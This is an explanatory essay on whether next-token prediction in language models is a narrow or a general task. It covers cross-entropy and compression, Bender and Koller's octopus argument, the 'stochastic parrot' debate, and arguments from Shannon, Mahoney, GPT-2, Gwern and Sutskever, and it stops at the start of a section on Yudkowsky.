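# Is next-token prediction a narrow task or a general one?

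## What next-token prediction is, and what "narrow" and "general" mean

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the original text. This procedure doesn't specifically target translation, arithmetic or programming, yet systems built on it can do all three. Researchers disagree about whether that breadth comes from the task itself, from later training, or from neither.

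### Tokens and the training loop

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. It can be a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", common fragments that a model may treat as separate tokens, which helps it handle rare and compound words. Most developers choose the fragments with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that shortens text by merging characters that often occur side by side. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that models use tokens because short strings of tokens are easier to work with than long strings of characters.

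The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The dominant design is the transformer, in which the network's internal representation of each token takes in information from other tokens in the passage. This lets the network connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

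Training begins with random weights. The developer feeds in a passage from a corpus of websites, books, articles and code, which often contains trillions of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that comes next, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. After enough repetitions, a model that receives "To be or not to" will put most of its probability on "be".

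Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the answers. A passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 predictions to make, each with a known next token. The "true" token is just the one the writer happened to use. After "I really like", both "chocolate" and "music" are sensible, but training counts only the one in the text as correct.

To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model can produce quite different texts from the same prompt.

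A model that predicts single tokens also has a probability for whole texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given". The rule holds exactly for every sequence, so splitting a sequence's probability into next-token probabilities loses no information. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities in every context would also have the right probability for every essay, proof and program.

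Models differ in how much of the earlier text they can use. The old n-gram models used only the last few tokens, so they could not capture long-range dependencies. Including more tokens made the number of parameters grow very quickly.

### Scoring a prediction

Training needs one number to push down. For a single token that number is the surprisal: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token that the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss:

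$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to 6 bits. The chain rule gives the same total, since the three probabilities multiply to 1/64 and 64 is 2 to the sixth power. The average loss is 2 bits per token.

Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. In the example, raising 2 to the power of the loss gives 4, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Many researchers use natural logarithms instead, which makes the loss in the example about 1.39 and leaves the perplexity at 4. Raschka (2026) uses them in a worked explanation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

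A model can score well on text that it has memorised, so evaluators measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. Perplexity also depends on how the text is divided into tokens, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns, so raw values from models with different vocabularies are not comparable. Both points matter for reading the loss figures for 13 models that OpenAI released with Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Those figures come from one fixed held-out sample of the company's own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

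### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns a model's probabilities into such codes. The length of the code is approximately the sum of the tokens' surprisals (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026), or 6 bits for the three-token text above. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) states that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective".

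Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of 2026 news with several Qwen3 models released a year before the articles appeared. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The ordinary compression program gzip used about 3.0, the smallest Qwen3 model used 0.80, and a model more than twenty times larger used 0.60. The gap was narrower on *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented idiom, where gzip used 3.7 and the larger model used 1.9.

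This comparison favors the language models because it leaves out their own size, even though the receiver needs the model to unpack the file. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that it would have to compress nearly 3 gigabytes of similar text to beat zstd, another ordinary compressor, with its own size included. The sender and receiver can avoid sending the weights if they start from the same random weights and train identical copies in step as the data arrive. The compressed size is then the total of the loss over training, plus a little for the code, so a model that learns faster compresses its training text better.

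### From base model to product

Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer, as if continuing an exam paper.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it to predict good responses to sample requests, and scoring it token by token as before. Then people rank alternative answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that ranks highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out a full attempt at a problem, a program checks the answer or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The model has no given text to match at this stage, so a solution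 that nobody has written down earns full reward if it passes the check.

Developers therefore do not train the leading systems of 2026 on next-token prediction alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. These accounts differ slightly, because "teach" suggests that post-training adds abilities, while "access" suggests that pretraining had already supplied them. Much of the argument over next-token prediction depends on which description is more accurate.

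A post-trained model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description at that level. In a base model, the probabilities estimate how a text from the corpus would continue, but after reinforcement learning they are better understood as setting how often the system chooses each possible next token, whether or not any person would have written it. Lin also rejects the idea that post-training adds a removable filter over an unchanged core, because it alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

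The product that people use adds standing instructions, safety filters and often tools to the model. With tools, a surrounding program runs some of the model's output as commands, such as database queries, and puts the results into the next input. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A product may also contain several models. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower one for harder problems and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company kept training the router on signals that included users' choices and measured correctness.

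So an impressive result from a 2026 product is only indirect evidence about what next-token prediction achieves. Base models give more direct evidence, though the public can rarely use the strongest ones.

### Narrow and general

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A general system is competent at many different kinds of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. The difference is a matter of degree, and neither word implies that a system is conscious or thinks like a human.

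Both definitions rely on counting tasks, which is hard because there is more than one way to count them. Next-token prediction is a single task if we count scoring rules, but it looks like many if we count the kinds of things to predict, such as the next move in a recorded chess game, the last line of a proof, or the English half of a bilingual menu. Both counts are reasonable, and people who disagree about whether the task is narrow are sometimes only counting differently.

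The condition about individual training also needs care, because web text used for pretraining can contain many examples of a task that the developer never trained the model on separately. Millière and Buckner observe that if the text includes thousands of chess game transcripts, it is not so mysterious that the model can produce plausible-looking moves. Competence on a task is stronger evidence of generality when the training text contains little that resembles the task.

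People who call a language model narrow or general may be talking about different things. They may mean its training objective, meaning what the model is scored on during training. They may mean its behaviour, the range of tasks it performs. Or they may mean its internal mechanisms, and whether the network computes its answers by procedures that carry over to new cases or by many special-purpose tricks and stored examples.

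A system can be narrow in one of these senses and general in another. A pocket calculator has no training objective and its behaviour is very narrow, but its mechanism is fully general within arithmetic. The circuit that adds two numbers works for any pair that fits the display, including pairs nobody has ever entered, whereas a memorised table would cover only the sums stored in it. A chess engine is narrow in its aim and behaviour, since it only plays chess. But the core of many engines is a search through possible moves and replies, and much the same search would play draughts if given the rules.

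The opposite combination exists only in a thought experiment. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation on any subject by looking up each reply in a huge database of possible conversations. Its conversational behaviour would be general even though its mechanism was only retrieval. No one could build such a database, but the example shows that we can't infer a system's mechanism from its broad performance alone.

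Claims about the objective, a model's behaviour and its mechanisms therefore need different evidence. Researchers can analyse the objective mathematically before any model exists. To study behaviour, they need to test a trained model, preferably on problems unlike those in its training text. To study mechanisms, they need to look inside the network and intervene on what they find. Evidence for one kind of claim does not necessarily settle another. A proof about the objective may not establish what a particular network has learned, and researchers may still not know how a network with a high test score produced its answers.

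There are three main views on whether next-token prediction is narrow or general. Some people think the task is narrow and so is any system trained on it, because the system learns which word forms tend to follow which and has no access to meaning. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called such a system a "stochastic parrot" in 2021. Others think predicting human text is a meta-task, one that a system cannot do well without doing many other tasks, because the next word often depends on facts and on the writer's reasoning and intentions. A third group thinks we cannot tell from the training objective how general a system is, and can find out only by studying the trained system.

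## The case that predicting text is a narrow task

The most developed argument against language models concerns meaning, and it predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) wrote that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". The leading models then were BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, but Bender and Koller meant the claim to hold for a model of any size. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

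### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning links forms to something that is not language. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of things people intend to communicate, then meaning is a relation between the two:

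$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each member of $M$ is a pair $(e, i)$ of an expression $e$ and an intent $i$ that $e$ can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Intents can also concern abstract worlds, and the paper's examples include bank accounts and computer file systems.

Conventional meaning lies between the two. It is the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same whenever people use it. A listener combines it with the situation and a guess about what the speaker wants. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. Conventional meaning also connects language to things outside it, because it must allow some test of whether a sentence is true.

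A corpus contains expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on a corpus has too little information to learn the relation between the two, and that more text doesn't help because it also leaves out the intents.

This argument depends on its definition of meaning, which some researchers reject. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the meaning of a concept comes from its role among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which people understand without perceiving them. Text records the relations between such concepts very well, so a model could have a good deal of meaning without perceiving any objects. Whether it does depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which Piantadosi and Hill think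 nobody can determine from its architecture, training data or objective.

Bender and Koller had anticipated this objection and answered that relations among expressions, however deep, leave out the purpose of language, which is to convey what somebody intends. The dispute is partly over the word "meaning". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, such as knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle, from referential semantics, which connects the word "car" to actual cars. Søgaard suspects that people who deny models any semantics would, if pressed, deny them only the referential kind.

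Another reply accepts that meaning needs reference but treats reference as easier to acquire. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. Søgaard finds this too permissive as a test of understanding, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would also pass.

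Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. Eventually it predicts B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

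O manages small talk well because it mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A accepts the reply, and Bender and Koller point out that its meaning comes entirely from A's interpretation. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O can't help, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat A first.

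The philosopher John Searle told a similar story in 1980 about a person who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. Searle assumed that the answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's but denied that the person would understand Chinese. Bender and Koller go further and expect the answers to go wrong eventually, which makes part of their argument testable. They prompted GPT-2 with the bear emergency, and one of its five completions advised A to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

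Bender and Koller acknowledge that the bear problem tests reasoning and invention as well as meaning, so they add two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, since what the training data leave out makes them unfair.

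They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from a live speaker but not from television or radio. This is imperfect evidence for the argument, because television shows pictures along with speech, so the children who watched it had more than form and still didn't learn. The studies suggest that children need interaction with people, which doesn't tell us much about what a network can learn from trillions of words.

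### What text carries about the world

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that real Java code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that pair an input with the output a program should give. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That looks wrong for a next-token predictor, because training already rewards it for predicting the expected output from the input when the two appear side by side in the text. Nobody has to explain to the model that it is reading a test.

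Ordinary prose has similar passages, such as an exam question with its answer or a recipe with a note on what went wrong. Many of the people whose writing is in a corpus had seen bears or read about them, and this affects which words they put next to each other, so text carries indirect evidence about the world. Bender and Koller don't deny this, but they write that what the octopus learns is "a reflection" of the speakers' intents and of the meaning relation, and that a reflection isn't enough.

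How much a system can do with only the reflection of meaning in text is an empirical question, and the paper underestimated this in its own examples. In an appendix, GPT-2 completed the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. The paper called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". But GPT-3, a larger model that OpenAI described in 2020 and had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when its prompt included a few worked examples.

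Bender and Koller chose arithmetic because they thought it required interpreting language in terms of an external world, in this case numbers. A defender can say that sums in text are only patterns of form, so a model can complete them without understanding numbers. Either arithmetic never required that interpretation, as this defense implies, or GPT-3 had acquired some of it.

By 2020 researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever matched those trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Søgaard takes a related result as evidence against the sceptics. Researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by aligning models' internal representations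 of each language, without any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations within text.

When a model succeeds at a task, a sceptic can always say that the task turned out not to need meaning. No success can then refute the claim that models lack meaning, but the claim no longer predicts anything that they will be unable to do.

### The stochastic parrot

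The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about whether language models have grown too big, and it covers the energy used in training, the biases in web text, and datasets too large to document. The phrase appears in a discussion of what can go wrong when people mistake generated text for words someone has thought through.

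"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of what the reader is thinking. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

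The passage draws on the argument about form and meaning, and on experiments in which researchers altered tests that models were passing. Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance when they added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how much the two overlapped. It did significantly worse than chance on questions designed to make that shortcut fail.

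Bender and colleagues conclude from such results that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do these tasks. The experiments show only that one model, BERT, took shortcuts on two tests. That is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't show that every system trained to predict text must work that way. BERT also isn't a next-token predictor, since it is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, though the 2021 paper counts both kinds of system as language models.

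The paper also explains why generated text impresses readers so easily. People automatically picture a text's writer and what that writer wants, even when no writer exists, so much of the coherence in generated text may come from the reader. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the paper, describes "stochastic parrot" as a name for the mistake of inferring from a model's fluent language that it is intelligent. The inference is mistaken, but that doesn't show that a fluent system lacks intelligence.

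In its least convincing sentence, the passage argues that the text can't have a basis in intent or a world model because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading, points out that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that, but defends the sentence on the grounds that the data preserve the form of this sharing and lose the intent behind it. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the claim that a model's text reflects no picture of the reader, because developers now use human feedback to fit answers to an imagined reader.

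Søgaard attributes to Mollo and Millière the view that chatbots can acquire reference by learning from this feedback from people, while the base models underneath, trained only on plain text, have none. Søgaard objects with a thought experiment in which a base model already converses so well that the feedback stage leaves every weight unchanged. The base model and the chatbot would then be identical files, yet on this view only the chatbot would understand language, and whether any further copy understood it would depend on which of the two it was copied from.

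### From "no meaning" to "just autocomplete"

Neither paper concludes that language models are narrow. That conclusion belongs to a popular argument, which usually appears in compressed form ("it only predicts the next word"). Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token takes nothing more than knowing which word forms tend to follow which.
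3. A system learns only what its training objective requires.
4. A system that knows only about word forms can do only a small family of tasks.
5. Therefore, a language model can do only a small family of tasks.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The papers support the first, because both define a language model as a system trained on string prediction. That premise is true of base models, but not of post-trained assistants.

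In Bender and Koller's octopus story, O predicts B well during small talk but fails when the bear arrives. If Bender and Koller are right about why, predicting what B would have said at that moment requires knowing what sticks and bears are. On their account, then, a system restricted to word forms would be a flawed predictor of human text. They claim that the training data supply only form. The popular argument turns this into the claim that the task needs only form, which their story contradicts.

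Neither paper defends the idea that a system learns only what its objective requires. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else. Søgaard examines a similar inference, from "the objective is purely syntactic" to "the model is syntax all the way down". It relies on the unstated premise that syntax is distinct from semantics and not enough to produce it, which Søgaard regards as an empirical claim. Bender and Koller's argument also depends on the training data, since they accept that a model could learn some meaning if its data included the right kind of information about the world.

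The 2021 paper gives a little support to the idea that learning only word forms limits a model to a small family of tasks. Its introduction states that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But the paper sets no limit on how many tasks those are, and its history of the field describes the range widening. Early models mostly helped speech recognisers and translation programs choose between candidate outputs, whereas by 2021 models could summarise documents and answer questions after very little further training.

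The family of tasks that involve only manipulating form may be very large. A computer can check a formal proof by looking only at the symbols and the rules for combining them, so proving theorems is arguably one of these tasks, and so is playing chess by written moves. A system could lack meaning by Bender and Koller's definition and still do both well. Connecting words to the world doesn't make a system general, either. A camera that can do nothing except print "coconut" whenever it sees one still connects the word to the fruit, which the octopus O never did.

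### What Bender says the phrase is for

Bender returned to the phrase in 2026, in a May essay and in a June interview with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, looks back on five years of other people using it. In these restatements she treats the phrase as a description of a kind of system, not as a hypothesis that experiments could confirm or refute. She declines to place models on a scale leading towards "AI", and allows that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a thin way. The last point is consistent with the 2020 paper, which mentioned adding photographs to the text as one way of giving a model some grounding.

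An article from January helps explain her refusal to rank models. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that work out protein shapes, choose chess moves, and translate and generate text, and grouping them together suggests that a single technology can do everything. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how far a language model has progressed from narrow AI to general AI. People who cite Bender to support calling language models "narrow AI" are attributing to her a scale that she rejects.

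Critics argue that the phrase, read strictly, covers only base models, and that if it is read loosely enough to include current assistants, the argument behind it no longer supports it. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes the first point and says that the models the term was coined for are "nothing like today's". Bender and Koller discuss systems that build on a language model and get further training on reading-comprehension questions. They say their arguments "do not apply to such scenarios", because those datasets specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, which is more than form. Human rankings of answers and programs that check solutions also add information that the original text lacked.

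According to AInauten's summary of the June interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, Bender says she never meant the phrase as an insult or as a label for all AI. It applies to large language models that people use to generate synthetic text. This excludes chess engines and protein models, but it doesn't limit the phrase to base models.

The 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives a reason to apply its argument to post-trained models too. A footnote argues that steering a model's output towards certain styles or topics doesn't give it communicative intent, and proposes asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio similarly argues that tools make a model more useful without changing much about meaning, since a model that looks up a train's position receives it as more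 text. But in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers "stochastic flocks" to the parrot image for agentic systems, which carry out tasks over many steps.

Accountability gives the phrase a use that post-training can't make obsolete. But accountability is a social standard, and a system could fail it while doing many different tasks well. Other parts of the description are claims about how models work, so evidence can count against them even if they are called a description. For example, researchers can look inside a network to investigate whether its text draws on a model of the world, and they have since found world models in some networks trained only on prediction.

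## The case that predicting human text contains many tasks

People who think next-token prediction is general argue that it takes more than knowledge of which word forms follow which. Suppose a receipt in the training text lists three coffees at £4.20 each, then "Total: £", then "12.60". A model that predicts a four-digit price but assigns equal probability to every digit has a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, or 13 bits in total. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. Whoever produced the receipt calculated the total, and a model predicts it best by calculating it too.

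The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People write text in the course of other activities, such as calculating, arguing, translating and reporting events.
2. The next token often depends on the result of the activity.
3. Spelling, grammar and topic narrow down the possible tokens, but often don't settle which one comes next.
4. Once a model has used up those cues, it can lower its error further only by reproducing the activity or doing something equivalent.
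5. Human text records a huge range of activities, so a model with very low error would have to be able to do many different tasks.
6. Training can bring a real model's error that low.

The first five steps are about the task, and if they are right, next-token prediction is a meta-task. The sixth step is about systems that people can build, and it doesn't follow from the first five.

### From a guessing game to a test of AI

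The idea that prediction draws on everything a person knows about a language goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he set out to measure how much information a letter of English carries. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14 bits, using tables of letter pairs lowers it to 3.56, and using tables of triples lowers it to about 3.3. Nobody had tables for much longer strings, so Shannon used a person's predictions instead, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

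The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, learning the correct letter after each guess. In a passage about a reading lamp on a desk, the subject got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most of the mistakes came at the start of words and syllables, where the writer's thought could go in more directions. In another version, the subject kept guessing each character until it was right, and needed one guess for 79 of 102 characters.

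Subjects guessed the next letter more accurately when they knew more of the preceding text. With no earlier letters, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. A subject who knew the previous 14 letters guessed correctly on the first try in 60 of 100 cases, and one who knew the previous 100 letters did so in 80. Shannon estimated from such results that English carries about one bit of information per letter when a predictor can use long stretches of text.

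The experiment measured how well people predict, but didn't separate their knowledge of spelling from their knowledge of lamps. It also left open whether a machine would need the same knowledge to predict as well. Mahoney (1999) argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that it would. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the gap in "Roses are ___", so Mahoney proposed scoring AI by how well it compresses a standard text.

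The comparison was with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), sets out the link. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that people would produce the string $s$. A machine that knew $P$ for every string could choose its answer $a$ to a question $q$ with probability

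$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

where $qa$ is the question followed by the answer. Its answers would then have exactly the same distribution as a person's, and the judge could do no better than guess. The 1999 paper adds that the best possible compression is harder than passing the test. A machine might fool the judge by always giving the likeliest answer, but a perfect compressor needs the right probability for every answer, including the odd ones.

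This is a claim about a perfect predictor. Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn such a model from plain text alone. The 1999 paper has a little evidence about real programs, though none of those it tested could have answered a question about roses. Mahoney ran seven compressors on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The best needed 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character respectively, against an upper estimate of 1.3 from experiments with people. Mahoney then scrambled the books by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The scrambling hurt the better compressors more, which suggests that they had relied more on grammar and meaning.

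### Tasks written as text

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 turned the argument into a way of training a system to do many tasks. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), start from the usual description of learning one task, which is estimating the probability of an output given an input. A general system may have to do different things with the same input, such as translating a paragraph or summarising it, so it also needs to know the task:

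$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

Engineers often built the task into the network, for example by giving each task its own components, but words can also specify a task. McCann and colleagues showed in 2018 that one model could learn several tasks from examples written as sequences, such as "translate to french" followed by an English text and its French translation.

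Supervised training would score the model only on the French part of that sequence, while language-model training scores it on every token, including the French ones. A model that predicts the entire sequence as well as possible must therefore predict the translation as well as possible. Radford and colleagues conclude that the two objectives have the same optimum, at least with examples this tidy, and that the remaining problem is whether training can reach it in practice. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

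Web pages rarely label the tasks they contain, but many include demonstrations of them. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes a Canadian politician in French, adds "which translates as" and gives the English. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model trained on such text would begin to work out these tasks and perform them, because doing so would improve its predictions, and they tested this idea.

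"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes GPT-2, which was trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and tests it on tasks without further training. The F1, BLEU and ROUGE scores in the table measure how much the model's output overlaps with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2 | For comparison |
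|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 F1 | People score 89 |
| French to English | Example translations | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated sentences |
| English to French | Example translations | 5 BLEU | Slightly worse than replacing words one by one |
| Summarising news | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences |
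| Factual questions | Example questions and answers | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

Most of these scores are poor, and Radford and colleagues described the system as far from usable. Still, one training objective produced some ability at every task in the table. The French result surprised them because they had tried to remove non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. "TL;DR:", which people on the internet put before a summary, also worked as an instruction to summarise, and the summarising score fell by 6.4 points without it.

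GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage, which works fairly well without understanding the question. The model was doing several tasks, consistent with the argument, but partly by shortcuts like this one. According to the argument, such shortcuts stop being enough only at lower levels of error. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, was much better at picking up tasks from examples in its prompt.

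### The last fractions of a bit

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern explained GPT-3's success by describing what a model still has to learn as its error falls. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. The model then gets below 3 bits by learning associations between words, such as that a page mentioning Jefferson is more likely to mention Washington. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense.

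After that, an obvious improvement in the text may barely change the score. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns might give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that stating that someone is alive and calling them dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

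Gwern put human performance at around 0.7 bits per character and thought the best models were more than 0.4 bits behind. Everything the models still got wrong had to fall within that gap, including whether ice cream melts in a freezer and what a dozen schemers at a dinner party are plotting. Gwern wrote that "The last bits are deepest", meaning that the final improvements in prediction require the most intelligence.

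The examples support the claim that some of the last bits require reasoning, but they don't show that all of them do. A model can also save bits by remembering more facts, such as the rest of a quotation, a surname or a football score from 2014, so it could reach a person's average score with a very different mix of abilities. The larger Qwen3 model in Greene's compression test beat Gwern's figure for people on news, yet it was far from matching people at everything they write about. (The comparison is rough, because the texts were different.) Gwern's own condition for saying that a model understands was that it predict every string as well as a person could, which is much stricter than a good average.

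Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, gave the best-known example of a single token that takes a lot of reasoning to predict. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks the listener to imagine a long detective novel full of clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal. A reader who has worked out the plot can predict the name. Sutskever describes text as "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that compresses it well ends up representing the people and events that produced it. Pachocki, also of OpenAI, restated this view in 2026.

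The detective example shows why a perfect predictor would sometimes need to make deductions, but failing to make them barely raises an imperfect predictor's average loss. If a model assigns equal probability to six suspects, its loss on the culprit's name is 2.6 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that adds less than 0.00003 bits per token to the average. A model could also do better than chance by learning that authors tend to pick an unlikely suspect, or by memorizing a review that gave away the ending.

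Sutskever drew the stronger conclusion that a network understands a text more as it gets better at predicting the next word. This is a claim about trained systems, and the example of the novel can't establish it alone. In the same conversation, he said that models' reasoning still lagged behind some of their other abilities, and that letting them think out loud helped a great deal.

### When predicting is harder than writing

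Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He is replying to the objection that a model that perfectly predicts human text can only be as clever as the people who wrote it.

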